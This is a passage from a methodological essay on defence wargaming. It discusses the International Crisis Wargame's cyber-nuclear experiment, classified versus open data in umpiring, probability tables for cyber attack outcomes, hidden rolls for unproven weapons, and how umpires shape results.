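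The versions also differed in more than the aircraft, because one included four deaths. A third version, in which the crew parachuted to safety, would show whether the teams were reacting to the deaths or to an attack on a crewed aircraft.

With enough groups, designers can vary two things at once. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes how Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano gave each of more than 250 players one of four briefing packets. The packets varied whether the crisis began with a cyber attack and whether the players could respond with one. The method also works for AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* varied what experienced national security staff knew about a rival's use of AI and found no effect on their strategy.

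### The International Crisis Wargame

The International Crisis Wargame is a large experiment of this kind on cyber attacks against nuclear command systems, which leaders use to control their forces and order launches. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested three ideas about such attacks. The first is that a country that fears losing control of its nuclear weapons might fire first. The second is that doubt about whether its weapons would work might make it more careful. The third is that the main danger might be that the country holding the cyber weapon becomes overconfident.

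The game ran from 2018 to 2020 with 580 players in 115 teams, online and at places including the Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Argentina. Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State". Its neighbour, "Other State", was equally strong, and both had nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and took over the region. In the second, it invaded Our State and prepared its nuclear forces.

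The researchers randomly gave each team one of four combinations of handouts. Each team learned from one handout whether it had a cyber weapon against Other State's nuclear command system, and from the other whether its own system had a weakness that Other State could attack. An attack on either system would prevent nuclear launches for "an undetermined amount of time".

The game had no live opponent and no adjudication. Each team wrote a plan, chose its actions from a list of sixteen and ranked its objectives. Players then filled in separate surveys about their reasons. The second scenario started the same way whatever a team had done in the first, so no umpire's ruling could explain a difference between teams. In *Wargaming as a Methodology*, Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021) describe the game as an attempt to bring the repetition and control of social science experiments into wargaming.

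The table combines the results with the team counts in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. Fewer teams played the second scenario because some early sessions stopped after the first.

| What the team had | Teams in first and second scenario | Nuclear alert in first scenario | Nuclear attack in second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon and weakness | 30, 26 | 38% | 11% |
| Cyber weapon only | 27, 24 | 41% | 21% |
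| Weakness only | 30, 23 | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28, 24 | 28% | 0% |

No team chose a nuclear attack in the first scenario. In the second, about eight did, and all had the cyber weapon. The researchers report percentages without significance tests, but if the weapon had made no difference, random assignment would have produced that pattern less than once in 200 times. The gap in nuclear alerts in the first scenario is weaker evidence, as is the gap between 21 and 11 per cent, which is the difference between about five teams and about three.

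Fear of the weakness did not lead teams to fire first. Among players whose team had only the weakness, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. But many teams tried to get round it by letting lower commanders launch nuclear weapons or by automating the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate after a successful attack on the command system, even if no nuclear weapon had landed. Schneider and colleagues see this as a route to accidental nuclear war.

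Teams were much more willing to use their own cyber weapon. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of teams with only the weapon used it, as did 92 per cent of those that also had the weakness. Of the forty-three teams that wrote about disabling or destroying Other State's nuclear forces, twenty relied on the cyber attack alone, nineteen combined it with other kinds of attack, and only four left it out.

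Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in cyber weapons is more dangerous than fear of them. The difference between the conditions supports their claim about fear. Overconfidence is harder to show, because the handout said that the team's weapon had "a high probability of success", and a team was not overconfident if it simply believed what it was told.

The researchers answer that the two handouts used nearly the same words, yet players trusted the weapon and played down the weakness. But the handout on the weakness gave only Other State's own assessment that its attack would probably work, and a careful player might reasonably trust that less.

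The lack of an opponent is another limit. Reddie and colleagues point out that players could not change the course of the game through their decisions, which may have made them less involved. Schneider and colleagues did find some signs of involvement. In a comparison with an online version of the game, 97.5 per cent of the players answered questions about the scenario correctly, against 73 per cent of people who only took a survey. Many teams also planned for what Other State might do next.

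But planning a nuclear attack is easier than ordering one. Reid Pauly, a political scientist, told the Naval War College meeting about a Cold War game in which a Red team had submitted a nuclear strike order as a contingency. A participant at the meeting thought the staff should have asked the team again before carrying it out, because it is "much easier to draft a contingent order than to actually give the order". The teams in the International Crisis Wargame never had to order an attack either.

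About 71 per cent of the players were American, and only 16 per cent described themselves as nuclear experts. The two countries in the game were equally strong. When the researchers asked about a stronger or weaker opponent, at least 40 per cent of players said they would have used cyber attacks more.

### Results that depend on the designers

Fixing an effect in a wargame does not show how likely it is. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that a cyber weapon as effective as the one in their game is unlikely to exist unless a country has a highly centralised command system with few backups. In the game, 21 per cent of teams used nuclear weapons after hearing that they had this very unusual weapon, so the figure is not an estimate of the risk of nuclear use in a real crisis.

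Once players are told a result, they also no longer face decisions that depend on not knowing it, such as whether Blue should risk its bombers. The International Crisis Wargame avoided this by fixing what teams knew about the weapon and ending before anyone learned whether it had worked.

**Players may not accept what the designers have fixed.** In the second scenario, just over 30 per cent of the teams without the cyber weapon planned to use one, although their handout said they had no access to Other State's system. The form may have encouraged them, since every team's list of sixteen actions included a cyber attack on nuclear command systems. But many of these teams built their whole plan around the attack. Many teams with the weakness also planned to repair it, although the handout said it was unclear how to do so.

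For Schneider and colleagues, this is evidence of what people believe about cyber weapons, and it is probably their best evidence of overconfidence. It also makes the conditions harder to compare, because some teams in the "no weapon" conditions played as if they had one. In other games, staff could ask players privately whether they believed the announced effect and report the doubters' decisions separately.

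**The designers' choice can influence the conclusion.** An article in Lawfare warns that adjudication by a game's own designers can bias results towards what a sponsor wants, and recommends controlled experiments instead. An experiment stops an umpire from favouring one side during play, but a sponsor who wants money for cyber weapons could still ask for a handout stating that they will succeed. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017) recommends that an independent board review a game's assumptions and its data on capabilities, which would include the wording of the handouts.

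Schneider and colleagues had good reason to choose such a powerful weapon, because earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely change behaviour. If even this weapon had made no difference, they could have concluded that weaker ones would not either. But it did make a difference, and because they tested only one strong version, their results don't show how much weaker the weapon could be before teams stopped relying on it.

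### Several fixed values

The usual reply is to fix the effect at several values that bracket the unknown one. Designers could tell some teams that their cyber weapon has a 90 per cent chance of working, others 50 per cent and others 10 per cent. If all the teams plan the same attacks, designers don't need the true figure to predict what players will do. If teams stop relying on the weapon somewhere between 50 and 10 per cent, designers know which range to study next. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* describes current thinking as full of contradictions about when cyber operations make a nuclear crisis more dangerous, and studying that question requires testing more than one value.

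Testing three levels of the weapon, each with and without the weakness, would take six conditions. With 28 teams of five in each, the designers would need 840 players, and finding 580 took two years. A small exploratory game could run only the two extremes, which would at least show whether the unknown might matter.

A designer who ran only complete success and complete failure would miss the most dangerous case, though, so at least one version of the game should have the cyber attack partly work. If the attack cuts Other State off from all its missiles, Other State cannot fire them, and if the attack fails completely, Other State has little reason to hurry. But if Other State loses access to half of its missiles, it might fire the rest before losing those too.

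## Whether access to secret data improves rulings

Schneider and colleagues could print their handouts because their cyber weapon was fictional. A designer who wants players to use a real one has to find out what it does, and the people who know are usually not allowed to say. Some wargamers conclude that games should run at a higher classification level so that umpires can stop guessing. Others reply that the secret data are scattered, untested in war, or of little use if players and readers can't see them.

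### What officials say is missing

The main official evidence for wider access is GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review of the Defense Department's wargames by the US Congress's audit office. Officials told the auditors that games run without the relevant secrets can have less realistic outcomes, from which players draw flawed conclusions. They were mostly worried about access for outside organisations, such as contractors and government-funded research centres. US Indo-Pacific Command, which would lead a war against China, relies on such organisations for almost all its games. In several cases, these organisations could not get highly classified data from the intelligence agencies.

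One official described a research centre that did not know about certain underwater capabilities and so could not rule properly on players' moves. GAO lists the case under lack of expertise, not lack of access, so a higher clearance might not have helped. But secrecy does seem to make submarine warfare harder to adjudicate. Burns and colleagues report that speakers at the Naval War College meeting named classification as an obstacle.

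The college's Halsey games are classified no higher than Secret. If an agency has learned from a Top Secret source that a Chinese missile often fails to launch, the Halsey tables may still show it as reliable. But the limit also allows every student to open the tables and the fleets to borrow the games.

More secrecy also requires more secure rooms. The Marine Corps told GAO that a shortage of them severely limited its most highly classified games. It was building a $79 million centre in Virginia, due to open in 2023, and expected the centre to double the number of games it could run.

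Staff also have trouble learning from one another's games, partly because of secrecy. The department's shared wargame repository holds nothing classified above Secret. Officials also found it hard to navigate, and some did not upload their games or know that the repository existed.

The department accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations, which included managing wargame data better. But the auditors collected opinions about access to secret data and did not compare the rulings of umpires who had it with those of umpires who didn't.

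### Why a clearance may not be enough

A clearance means that the government trusts someone with information up to a certain level, such as Secret or Top Secret, but it does not entitle them to see everything at that level. A compartmented programme admits people by name, and only if their work requires it. Even the existence of some programmes is secret. An umpire may therefore learn nothing about Blue's newest weapon when a game moves from Secret to Top Secret.

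Kollars and Schechter warn in their Atlantic Council paper that even the leaders of major agencies may not know which cyber initiatives are growing and which have ended.

Suppose Blue has a secret jammer that can blind Red's radars, and Blue's air commander is cleared to know about it but the umpire is not. The commander can't mention the jammer in an order. If he plans without it, Blue fights worse than it would in a real war. If he sends in the bombers and counts on the jammer without saying so, the umpire sees a reckless raid and rules that Red shoots down most of the bombers. He could write that the radars will fail for reasons he can't discuss, but then the umpire has to take his word for it, and everyone who reads the order learns that Blue is keeping something secret.

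The umpire can also know a secret that the player does not. This may be realistic, since a commander might not hear about a secret weapon until a war starts. But if the umpire knows that Red has a secret defence against ordinary jamming, she has to rule that Blue's jamming fails and can't tell Blue's commander why.

### How a ruling can reveal a secret

Players can work out a secret from results alone. Suppose, using invented figures, that they think there is a one in ten chance that Blue has the secret jammer. An ordinary jammer blinds a radar in 20 per cent of attempts, and the secret one in 90 per cent. Blue tries to jam a radar, and the umpire reports that it has gone blank.

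In 100 such games, Blue would have the secret jammer in 10, and it would work in 9 of those. Blue would have only the ordinary jammer in the other 90, and it would work in 18. So 9 of the 27 successes would come from the secret jammer, and after one success the players should put the chance that it exists at one in three. They should raise that to 69 per cent if Blue succeeds again with a fresh roll, and to 91 per cent after a third success.

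The die rolls do little to protect the secret, because an ordinary jammer would rarely succeed three times in a row. If the umpire announced the odds before rolling, the players would know after one attempt. Refusing to rule also does little to protect the secret if the umpire refuses only when a secret weapon is involved.

More people now know the secret, and some of them will write reports, although it doesn't go straight to the enemy because Red's players in an American game are normally Americans. The risk is greater in large games and games with allies. A Navy logistics game that GAO observed had more than 200 participants, including players from Australia and Japan. The Army office that tests future concepts keeps its games at a classification level it can share with America's four partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Raising the classification of such games could exclude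 some of the people whose decisions they are meant to study.

According to a proposal reported by INFORMS, secrecy keeps academics, businesses and hobby wargamers out of cyber games and leaves the subject to a few specialists who may have fixed opinions.

### CSIS's open game about Taiwan

In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) argue that a game doesn't need classified data to be credible. For the think tank CSIS, they designed a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026 and ran it 24 times using only unclassified data. The invasion failed in most runs, with heavy losses on all sides.

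They give three reasons for doing without secret data. First, much of what used to be secret is now public. They used Google Earth to find China's underground airfields and measure the parking space at its air bases, which would have required spy planes during the Cold War.

Secret figures can also be wrong, partly because so few people can question them. Classified US Air Force tests projected that the AIM-9J, an air-to-air missile, would hit 92 per cent of the time. Analysts found after the Vietnam War that it had hit 13 per cent of the time.

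Their third reason is that history can be a better guide than data on weapons. Before the 1991 Gulf War, classified models with accurate weapons data predicted 20,000 to 30,000 casualties, because the modelers assumed that Iraqi troops would fight as well as Soviet ones. Some outside analysts looked at Israel's 1967 war instead and correctly predicted fewer.

These cases are good reasons not to trust a figure just because it is secret, but they don't show that an umpire is better off without it. The Gulf War models were wrong about the skill of the Iraqi army, not about what the weapons could do. An umpire who had never seen the AIM-9J tests would still have needed a figure from another source.

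Cancian and colleagues also claim that classified data might refine some numbers but would not change a game's outcomes. Their own game gives some reason to doubt this. After several runs, they realised the result depended heavily on whether an American cruise missile called JASSM could hit moving ships, which public sources did not settle. They ran the game under both assumptions, and China's invasion fleet lasted longer when the missile could not hit ships. Someone with access to classified data might have been able to tell them which assumption was correct.

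For secret weapons, the designers allowed only capabilities that a country had demonstrated or had concrete plans to field. Players often proposed imaginative cyber attacks, special operations and new systems, and the staff rejected any that didn't meet this standard. Some leaked details of classified programmes got into the game. The designers expected most other classified programmes to matter only after 2026, if they ever entered service.

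That is a sensible rule for a war a few years away, but it leaves open what counts as a demonstration. A designer using the rule now would have to decide whether American officials' claims about cyber attacks in Iran and Venezuela are enough.

Each side had cyber "exploits", meaning hidden ways into the other's systems. A player could either keep using an exploit to spy until it was detected or use it for one attack with a single effect. Under the rules, the victim of an attack then found and fixed the weakness. An attack could cut the power at some ports and slow China's landings, but it could not destroy the country's whole electrical grid. The game left out cyber attacks on the American homeland and on military command systems, although its designers accept that these might affect the fighting.

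Space gets much less attention. The chapter on the game's rules has no section on satellites, and none of the alternative assumptions the designers compare involves losing them. This could matter because American missiles in the game have to find ships at sea. But readers can see the omission and argue about it, which they couldn't do with a classified game.

Even this game is not completely open. One of the designers has a security clearance, so some of the game's models have to stay private until a government review confirms that they contain no secrets.

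Classified games about Taiwan reportedly give China a much better chance of winning. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they draw on intelligence assessments, high-resolution imagery and secret details of equipment. Those data may explain the difference, but Cancian and colleagues suggest other reasons. Many games cover only the first few days, when American forces are weakest. Some are designed to find weaknesses, some rely on the white cell's judgement, and some may be based on overestimates of China's weapons. These are informed guesses, since outsiders can't inspect the classified games. With so many possible differences, no one can tell from the results how much the secret data contributed.

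### Four ways to use or avoid the secret

Designers can get some of the benefit of secret data without telling everyone the secret. Each method has a cost:

| Method | What can leak | What is lost | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cleared cell | The secret, through a pattern of surprising results | The reasons for rulings | People admitted to the programme |
| Stand-in weapon | Real figures, if designers copy them | Ways to counter the real weapon | Anyone can check the rules, but only insiders can check the likeness |
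| Public range | The true figure, if the range is centred on it | A single answer | Anyone |
| Paired open and closed games | The secret's importance, if the two results are published | Time and secure rooms | Anyone for the open game, cleared people for both |

The Naval War College uses a version of **the cleared cell** when secrecy forces it to split up its umpires. Burns and colleagues do not describe how the groups combine their rulings, and combining them is probably the hardest part. If the open group rules that a radar guided a missile into Blue's bomber at 2 a.m., the cleared group can't then rule that Blue had jammed the radar at 1:30. So the cleared group has to rule first, or someone who can see everything has to correct the open group's account before the players receive it.

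The staff should also send every jamming order to the cleared group, including those that involve no secret. If they send only some, the open umpires will soon notice which ones. Sending them all takes time, and a cell with two hours per move has little to spare.

**A stand-in** is an invented weapon with effects similar to a real one's. The proposal in INFORMS compares using one to gaming a type of gun without the classified details of a particular model. Designers could give an invented cyber weapon the general traits of real ones, such as uncertain delay, uncertain effect and damage that may spread. Players can then discuss it freely, and people without clearances can take part.

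But players will respond to the invented weapon. If a small drone carries the real jammer, Red could try to shoot the drone down. A stand-in that just blinds a radar for half an hour gives Red nothing to shoot at. If the designers add a drone, they may reveal how the real jammer works.

Using a range in place of the true value works well when the secret is a number. Suppose a missile's true reach is 900 kilometres. If designers who know this publish a range of 800 to 1,000, readers will guess the middle. People without access can set the range more safely from public evidence, perhaps at 500 to 1,500. If Blue's plan works in the game whenever the missile reaches at least 700 kilometres, the designers can publish that threshold, and a planner who knows the true figure can compare the two without revealing it. CSIS did something similar when it ran its game with and without JASSM's ability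 to hit ships. The method fails if the secret is a kind of weapon that the people setting the range have never imagined.

**Paired games** come closest to testing whether access matters. The staff run the same scenario with public data and again with secret data, keeping the umpires' methods the same. If the same people play both, the public-data game has to come first, because they can't forget the secret data once they have seen it. They may then do better in the second game just because they have practised, so the staff should have another group play the public-data game twice to see how much practice helps.

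Comparisons between unclassified and classified games are hard to publish. If Blue loses the unclassified games and wins the classified ones, readers will learn that Blue has something important, even if the report doesn't name it. The Marine Corps releases unclassified summaries of some of its games, but a summary can't include a comparison that reveals the secret.

Paired games, one with secret data and one without, can show whether the data change the umpires' rulings, but not whether they make the rulings more accurate. A game that used the AIM-9J missile's classified test results would have produced different air battles from one that used a lower public guess of its hit rate, but the guess could easily have been closer to the hit rate in combat. Analysts learned that rate only after pilots had fired the missile in a war.

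## What success-or-failure rolls hide

After an umpire has set a missile's hit rate from secret or public data, someone still has to decide whether a particular missile hits. A success roll does this well because a missile either hits or misses. Cyber attacks and untested weapons can fail in more ways. They can work for a few minutes and then stop, or turn out never to have worked.

### Why umpires like a single roll

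A single roll is quick. In *CyberWar: 2025*, a teaching game by Long and Mulch, the software settles most attacks by drawing a number from 1 to 100. If the attacking server has a strength of four and the defending server has three, the attack succeeds on 43 or more, a 58 per cent chance. An umpire with dice could do the same in a few seconds.

Players can also see that the roll is fair. *The Information Warfighter Exercise Wargame* (Paul, Welch and colleagues, 2024) sets out rules for a US Marine Corps game in which two teams argue for their own actions and against each other's. A panel of judges then uses a structured process and dice to decide whether each action succeeds. A team that loses a roll can complain about the odds, but it can't claim that the judges chose the number rolled.

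Rolls also force players to plan for failure. If a cyber attack has a 70 per cent chance of working and the umpire always announces the most likely result, the attack always works and Blue never needs a second plan. With a roll, it fails three times in ten. Turnitsa defends randomness because no model can include everything that might matter in a real operation and no commander can foresee it all. Tom Mouat argues much the same in *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, and thinks learning from failure usually matters more than seeing who won.

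A game can use chance without limiting results to success or failure. Some players still dislike dice. Mouat has found that they associate dice with children's games or confuse taking a risk with gambling. He also accepts that chance can distract from leaders' decisions, and that many successful games do without it.

### Four ways the radar attack can end

For Blue's attack on Red's radars to succeed, Blue has to get into the network, the tool has to work, and the radars have to stay disabled for the half-hour the bombers need. Suppose Blue has a 0.7 chance of getting in, the tool then has a 0.8 chance of working, and if it works, the effect has a 0.6 chance of lasting long enough. (These figures are invented.) The chance of full success is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.336.

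An umpire using a success roll would give the attack a 34 per cent chance and call everything else a failure. But there are three kinds of failure, and each leaves Blue with a different decision:

| Result | Chance | Roll from 1 to 100 | What Blue has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radars stay dark long enough | 0.336 | 1–34 | Whether to send a second raid |
| Radars come back too soon | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.224 | 35–56 | Whether bombers already over Red should turn back |
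| Blue gets in but the tool fails | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 57–70 | Whether to try another tool before Red notices |
| Blue never gets in | 0.30 | 71–100 | Whether to delay the raid or take a safer route |

The umpire can still settle the attack with one roll, as in the earlier example of a target that might lose its mobility or firepower. In the matrix games that opanalytics.ca describes, the players accept the odds of each outcome before the roll.

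In a third of the failures, the radars still stop working for a while. If the umpire announces only that the attack failed, Red's missile crews will shoot at the bombers from the start, even though they would have been blind for the first part of the raid.

The umpire can also reveal the result in stages, which may change Blue's plan. In the earlier example of Blue's bombers, the bold plan was worth choosing only if the cyber attack had more than a 57 per cent chance of working. At the outset the chance is 34 per cent, so Blue should prefer the safer plan. Once Blue is inside the network, the chance rises to 48 per cent (0.8 × 0.6), which is still too low. If a patrol aircraft then reports that the radars have stopped transmitting, the chance rises to 60 per cent and the bold plan becomes slightly better. Blue's commander can't make that choice if the umpire rolls only once, after the bombers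 are committed, and announces only success or failure.

A panel of experts can hide just as much as a success-or-failure roll. Caffrey (2013), in *Wargaming for Defense Practitioners*, warns that panels typically settle on the most likely outcome and don't record the others. In the radar example, even the most likely outcome depends on how the panel divides the possibilities. Failure is almost twice as likely as success if the panel chooses between those two, but full success is the most likely of the four results in the table.

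The odds of each step can also depend on how Blue carried out the previous one. *Game-Theoretic Model and Experimental Investigation of Cyber Wargaming* (Colbert, Kott and Knachel, 2018) describes a criminal group that will earn $50,000 for getting through two layers of a munitions plant's network, using either a cheap, noisy tool or a stealthy one it must develop. Both tools have a 0.9 chance of getting through the outer layer, so an umpire who rolled only for getting into the network would treat them as equally effective. But the noisy tool will probably alert the defenders, which reduces its chance at the inner layer to 0.1, compared with 0.8 for the stealthy tool. The whole attack therefore works 9 per cent of the time with the noisy tool and 72 per cent with the stealthy one. After paying for the tools, the group would lose an average of $500 with the noisy tool and gain an average of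 $21,000 with the stealthy one.

Failures also differ in what the victim learns from them. In *CyberWar: 2025*, a player who survives an attack gets no sign that it happened. Long and Mulch recommend adding a warning. The game lets an attacker pose as another player, and the disguise holds even if the attack fails. A failed attack can therefore still start a quarrel between two other players.

How long an effect lasts matters too. The game's "deny" attack destroys a server for good, and Long and Mulch found it extremely powerful for a very lucky player. They suggest making it harder to obtain or use, or letting players rebuild their servers. Ransomware, which locks players out of their own networks, lasts at most five rounds, and the victim can end it sooner by paying or by removing it with a successful roll.

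Other wargamers grade results in different ways. In *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, Mouat takes an action with a 70 per cent chance of success and divides success into normal, culminating and unfortunate, and failure into common failure, defeat and disaster. An unfortunate success for Blue might be malware that blinds Red's radars but also blinds a neighbouring country's air traffic control. The Marine Corps game Ender's Rise scored how well Red understood Blue's position and ruled on each target separately. According to Burns and colleagues, Red had to describe what it was attacking and name its aim points, so if it was partly mistaken about Blue's position, it could hit some targets and miss others.

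Players also learn more from an open roll than they would in a war. INFORMS points out that the effects of interfering with a communications system may not be clear for years, or ever. If everybody at the table watches the die, Blue knows at once whether its malware worked, and Red may learn of the attack. The umpire can avoid this by rolling in private, but then the players can't see that the roll was fair.

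### A weapon that may not work at all

Suppose Blue uses a new jammer ten times in a game, and the experts give it a 50 per cent chance of working. They might mean that it works about half the time, because the weather and the distance vary. Or they might mean that nobody knows whether this kind of jammer works against Red's radars at all, and that the odds are even.

If the umpire rolls separately for each of the ten uses, the jammer will work between three and seven times in 89 per cent of games. It will work every time or fail every time in only two games out of 1,024. But if the doubt is about whether the jammer works at all, and a working jammer is reliable, it will either work all ten times or fail all ten times.

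Separate rolls therefore make an unproven weapon look like a proven one that works half the time. Blue's commander can make up for that failure rate by sending twice as many jammers. But if the design is faulty, twenty jammers are no better than ten, so a commander who is unsure of the design would do better to test one early or keep a plan that doesn't need them.

The umpire can fix this by making one hidden roll before the game to decide whether the technology works at all, and then rolling again for each use. For example, the jammer might have a 50 per cent chance of working at all. If it does, each use succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and if it doesn't, every use fails. Any single use then has a 40 per cent chance of success. If the umpire instead rolled only for each use, at 40 per cent, all ten uses would fail in about one game in 165. With the hidden roll, they all fail in about half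 of the games.

The hidden roll also lets players learn from each attempt. If they know the odds but not the result, one failed attempt should lower their estimate that the jammer is sound from 50 to 17 per cent, and a second should lower it to 4 per cent. After a single success, they know it is sound. With separate rolls at known odds, players learn nothing about the third attempt from two failures, so a commander who keeps trying is acting sensibly in the game but might lose aircraft needlessly by doing the same in a war.

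George Mason University's *Game Rules Kaliningrad 2018* (2018), written for a matrix game, lets a team write down a covert action, such as a cyber attack, and give it to the facilitator, who rolls for it without telling the other teams what it was or whether it worked. That hidden roll covers only one action, whereas the result of a roll for a new technology has to hold for the whole game. The umpire could seal that result in an envelope and open it in front of the players at the end to show that nobody changed it partway through.

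The hidden roll can have more than two results. In the earlier example, five experts estimated the chance that Blue's cyber attack would succeed at 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90 per cent. The umpire could secretly draw one of these estimates at the start of each game and use it for every attack of that kind. The weapon would then be weak in some games and strong in others, which reflects the experts' disagreement better than using the median of 40 per cent in every game.

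Designers also have to decide which weapons share a roll. If nobody knows whether a type of jammer can work at all, one roll should cover both sides' jammers. If the doubt is about whether Blue's engineers built theirs properly, Red's jammer should get a separate roll. Cyber tools that rely on the same flaw should share a roll, and if Red fixes the flaw during the game, they should all stop working at the same time.

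Sometimes one side would know beforehand whether a capability works. If Blue could have tested the jammer against a captured radar before the war, the umpire should tell Blue the result of the hidden roll and keep it from Red.

None of this shows whether the real jammer works. Caffrey considers wargames a good way to forecast how useful a technology would be once its performance is known, but not to determine whether it is feasible. Engineers still have to supply the 50 per cent estimate. With only two games, there is an even chance that the hidden roll will give the same result in both, so the staff may prefer to have the jammer work in one and fail in the other.

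### One game shows one branch

Caffrey describes each wargame as "one pass through a series of chance events", and each war as another. Even if all the odds in a game are right, its result may be unlikely.

With the odds in the radar example, the attack has a 29 per cent chance of never fully succeeding in three games. It takes eight games to have a better than 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one full success, and 59 games to have the same chance of seeing an event that has a 5 per cent chance of happening in each game.

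The model in CNA's *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024) simulates two or more sides trying to break into each other's networks and disable each other's defences. It runs in a fraction of a second, so analysts can repeat a fight hundreds or thousands of times, then change the starting conditions. Because the simulated commanders follow strategies written into the code, the model can show how often a plan works, but not what a worried general would do after it failed.

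To find that out, people have to play the **branches**, meaning the different ways the game could have gone after a roll. Some campaign models make this easier. STORM, for example, can restart from a checkpoint with new orders, according to Burns and colleagues. If the radars stayed off the first time, the staff could return to the last checkpoint before the attack and replay it with the radars coming back on early.

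Players who go back have already seen some of Red's plans. A new team would not have seen them, but it might decide differently because its members are different people. The staff can reduce the effect of players' prior knowledge by splitting the game at the roll. Blue divides into two groups that know the same things, each group gets a different result, and neither sees what happens to the other. This requires two groups of Red players, or umpires who can play Red twice.

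The Naval Postgraduate School made a related comparison in a game set around the Philippine island of Palawan. Burns and colleagues report that two Blue cells played at the same time, one with a set of capabilities called Undersea Constellation and one without, so that the students could compare the results. As with RAND's robot games, each version was played only once, so any difference in the results could be due to luck.

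Game staff cannot play every branch. An attack with four possible results, repeated over three moves, produces 64 branches, and in the Navy Warfare Development Command's email games, even one extra move would take a month. The best rolls to branch from are those that could easily have gone the other way and, if they had, would have changed what the players did next.

A quicker method is to stop after an important roll and ask the players what they would have done if it had gone differently. This takes a few minutes, but a stated plan is weaker evidence than a decision made in a second game.

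However much the staff replay, their report should name the rolls each finding depends on. Suppose Blue won because the radars stayed dark, which had a 34 per cent chance, and a missile salvo sank Red's last destroyer, which had a 50 per cent chance. Blue needed both, and the chance of both was only 17 per cent. If a sponsor reads only that Blue's plan worked, which is true of that game, they may buy the wrong equipment.

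Other findings don't depend on the rolls. If Blue's staff took six hours to agree on a target before the cyber attack began, that delay would have been the same whether or not the attack worked. Recording the odds and result of each important roll as it happens makes it much easier to separate the two kinds of finding afterwards.

Caffrey wants reports to separate what the designers put into a game from what came out of it, and to state how much confidence the result deserves. He trusts many runs more than one, but cautions that even many runs seldom match the real spread of outcomes, because the real Red and Blue may act differently from the players and the umpires may rule incorrectly.

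### The cost of more outcomes

Writing extra outcomes takes time. Global 14B had hundreds of orders per move, and the umpires could not have written a table of four results for each one. Caffrey describes a general trade-off in which a game with a fixed amount of time can cover a wider subject or represent it in finer detail only by giving up something else. He adds that covering everything relevant generally improves accuracy more than adding detail does.

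Rolling on a table takes little longer than making a success roll. Most of the extra work is in writing the table and keeping track of what follows, such as when the radars come back on. Before the game, designers can write tables for the few actions that could decide its outcome, and umpires can use success rolls for the rest. A success roll is probably enough for a patrol boat's attempt to find a fishing vessel.

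The more serious objection is that extra outcomes add false detail. The table for the radar attack rests on three guesses, while a success roll needs only one. Wargame Developments (2019), a society of wargamers, warns in its handbook against working out results for whole formations from the actions of individuals, because a small error multiplied many times can seriously distort the final result. Errors can also compound when probabilities are multiplied. The table puts the chance of full success at 34 per cent, but the true figure is 21 per cent if all three guesses are 0.1 too high, and 50 per cent if they are all 0.1 too low.

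Colbert and colleagues applied their method to a tabletop game about a cyber attack on an imaginary food factory, using odds estimated by the players. One security measure halved the attackers' chances at each of three layers, leaving them with 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, of their original chance of success. If the players had estimated 0.6 instead of 0.5, the result would have been 21.6 per cent. Colbert and colleagues caution that asking experts for such figures can be expensive and produce subjective or inconsistent answers.

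A single guess is open to these errors too, because an expert who gives the whole radar attack a 34 per cent chance still has to consider whether Blue can get in, whether the tool will work and how long the effect will last. If the steps are in a table, other people can at least correct them one at a time.

But the table doesn't need more results than the players can use. If Blue's commander would send the bombers by the safer route both when Blue never gets in and when the tool fails, the umpire can merge those two rows into one with a combined chance of 44 per cent. The row in which the radars come back too soon should stay separate, because by then the bombers are already over Red's territory.

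## How much the result depends on the umpire

An umpire chose the odds in the radar table and would decide which rows to merge. Another equally well-informed umpire might give Blue's cyber attack a 50 per cent chance of full success instead of 34 per cent.

Downes-Martin argues that the common methods fail on novel problems because umpires are really the dominant players, while designers make the players' decisions the main output of the game. His argument is more about games that explore unfamiliar situations than games that teach officers about well-understood ones.

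### How an umpire's belief becomes a finding

An umpire can dominate a game without favouring either side. Suppose she believes that cyber attacks usually work, so she rules that Blue's attack on Red's radars succeeds, and then that its attack on a port does too. By the third move, Blue orders little except cyber attacks, and Red is moving people into network defence. The analysts report that both sides came to see cyber attacks as decisive. The report is accurate, but the players reached that view because of what the umpire believed before the game began.

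This is a problem for Pete Pellegrino's advice to watch the players' decisions and not the umpires' output. The advice works for a player's first decision after a result that the designers fixed in advance. Over several moves, the umpires' earlier rulings influence the players' decisions, so analysts can't study the two separately.

Downes-Martin's answer, as Epstein summarises it, is to record the reasoning behind decisions and analyse the umpires' behaviour in the same way as the players'. If Blue's commander says she ordered a third cyber attack because the first two had worked, her choice depended on the umpire's rulings. If she says that her bombers would otherwise have to cross two belts of radar, she might well have made the same choice under a different umpire. The staff need to ask her at the time, because people who know how a move turned out tend to remember better reasons for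 it than they had.

An umpire has more influence on the result when less is known about the weapon. If tests show that a missile hits 50 per cent of the time, an umpire can't easily rule as if it hit 90 per cent of the time. But when five experts' estimates of a cyber attack's chance of success range from 20 to 90 per cent, the umpire can choose almost any figure and find an expert to support it.

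### Forgotten assumptions

*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) tries to list the ways professional wargames fail. The team, which included Downes-Martin, came from CNA and the Naval War College. They call a game healthy if it meets its objectives, and anything that stops it from doing so a pathology. They first listed 21 failures from memory but decided that this list had no theory behind it, so they went through each part of a game and looked for what could go wrong. They count controllers as participants, along with players.

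One of the pathologies is the "hand wave", which Epstein describes as an event that breaks the game's rules because the umpires have not kept track of their assumptions.

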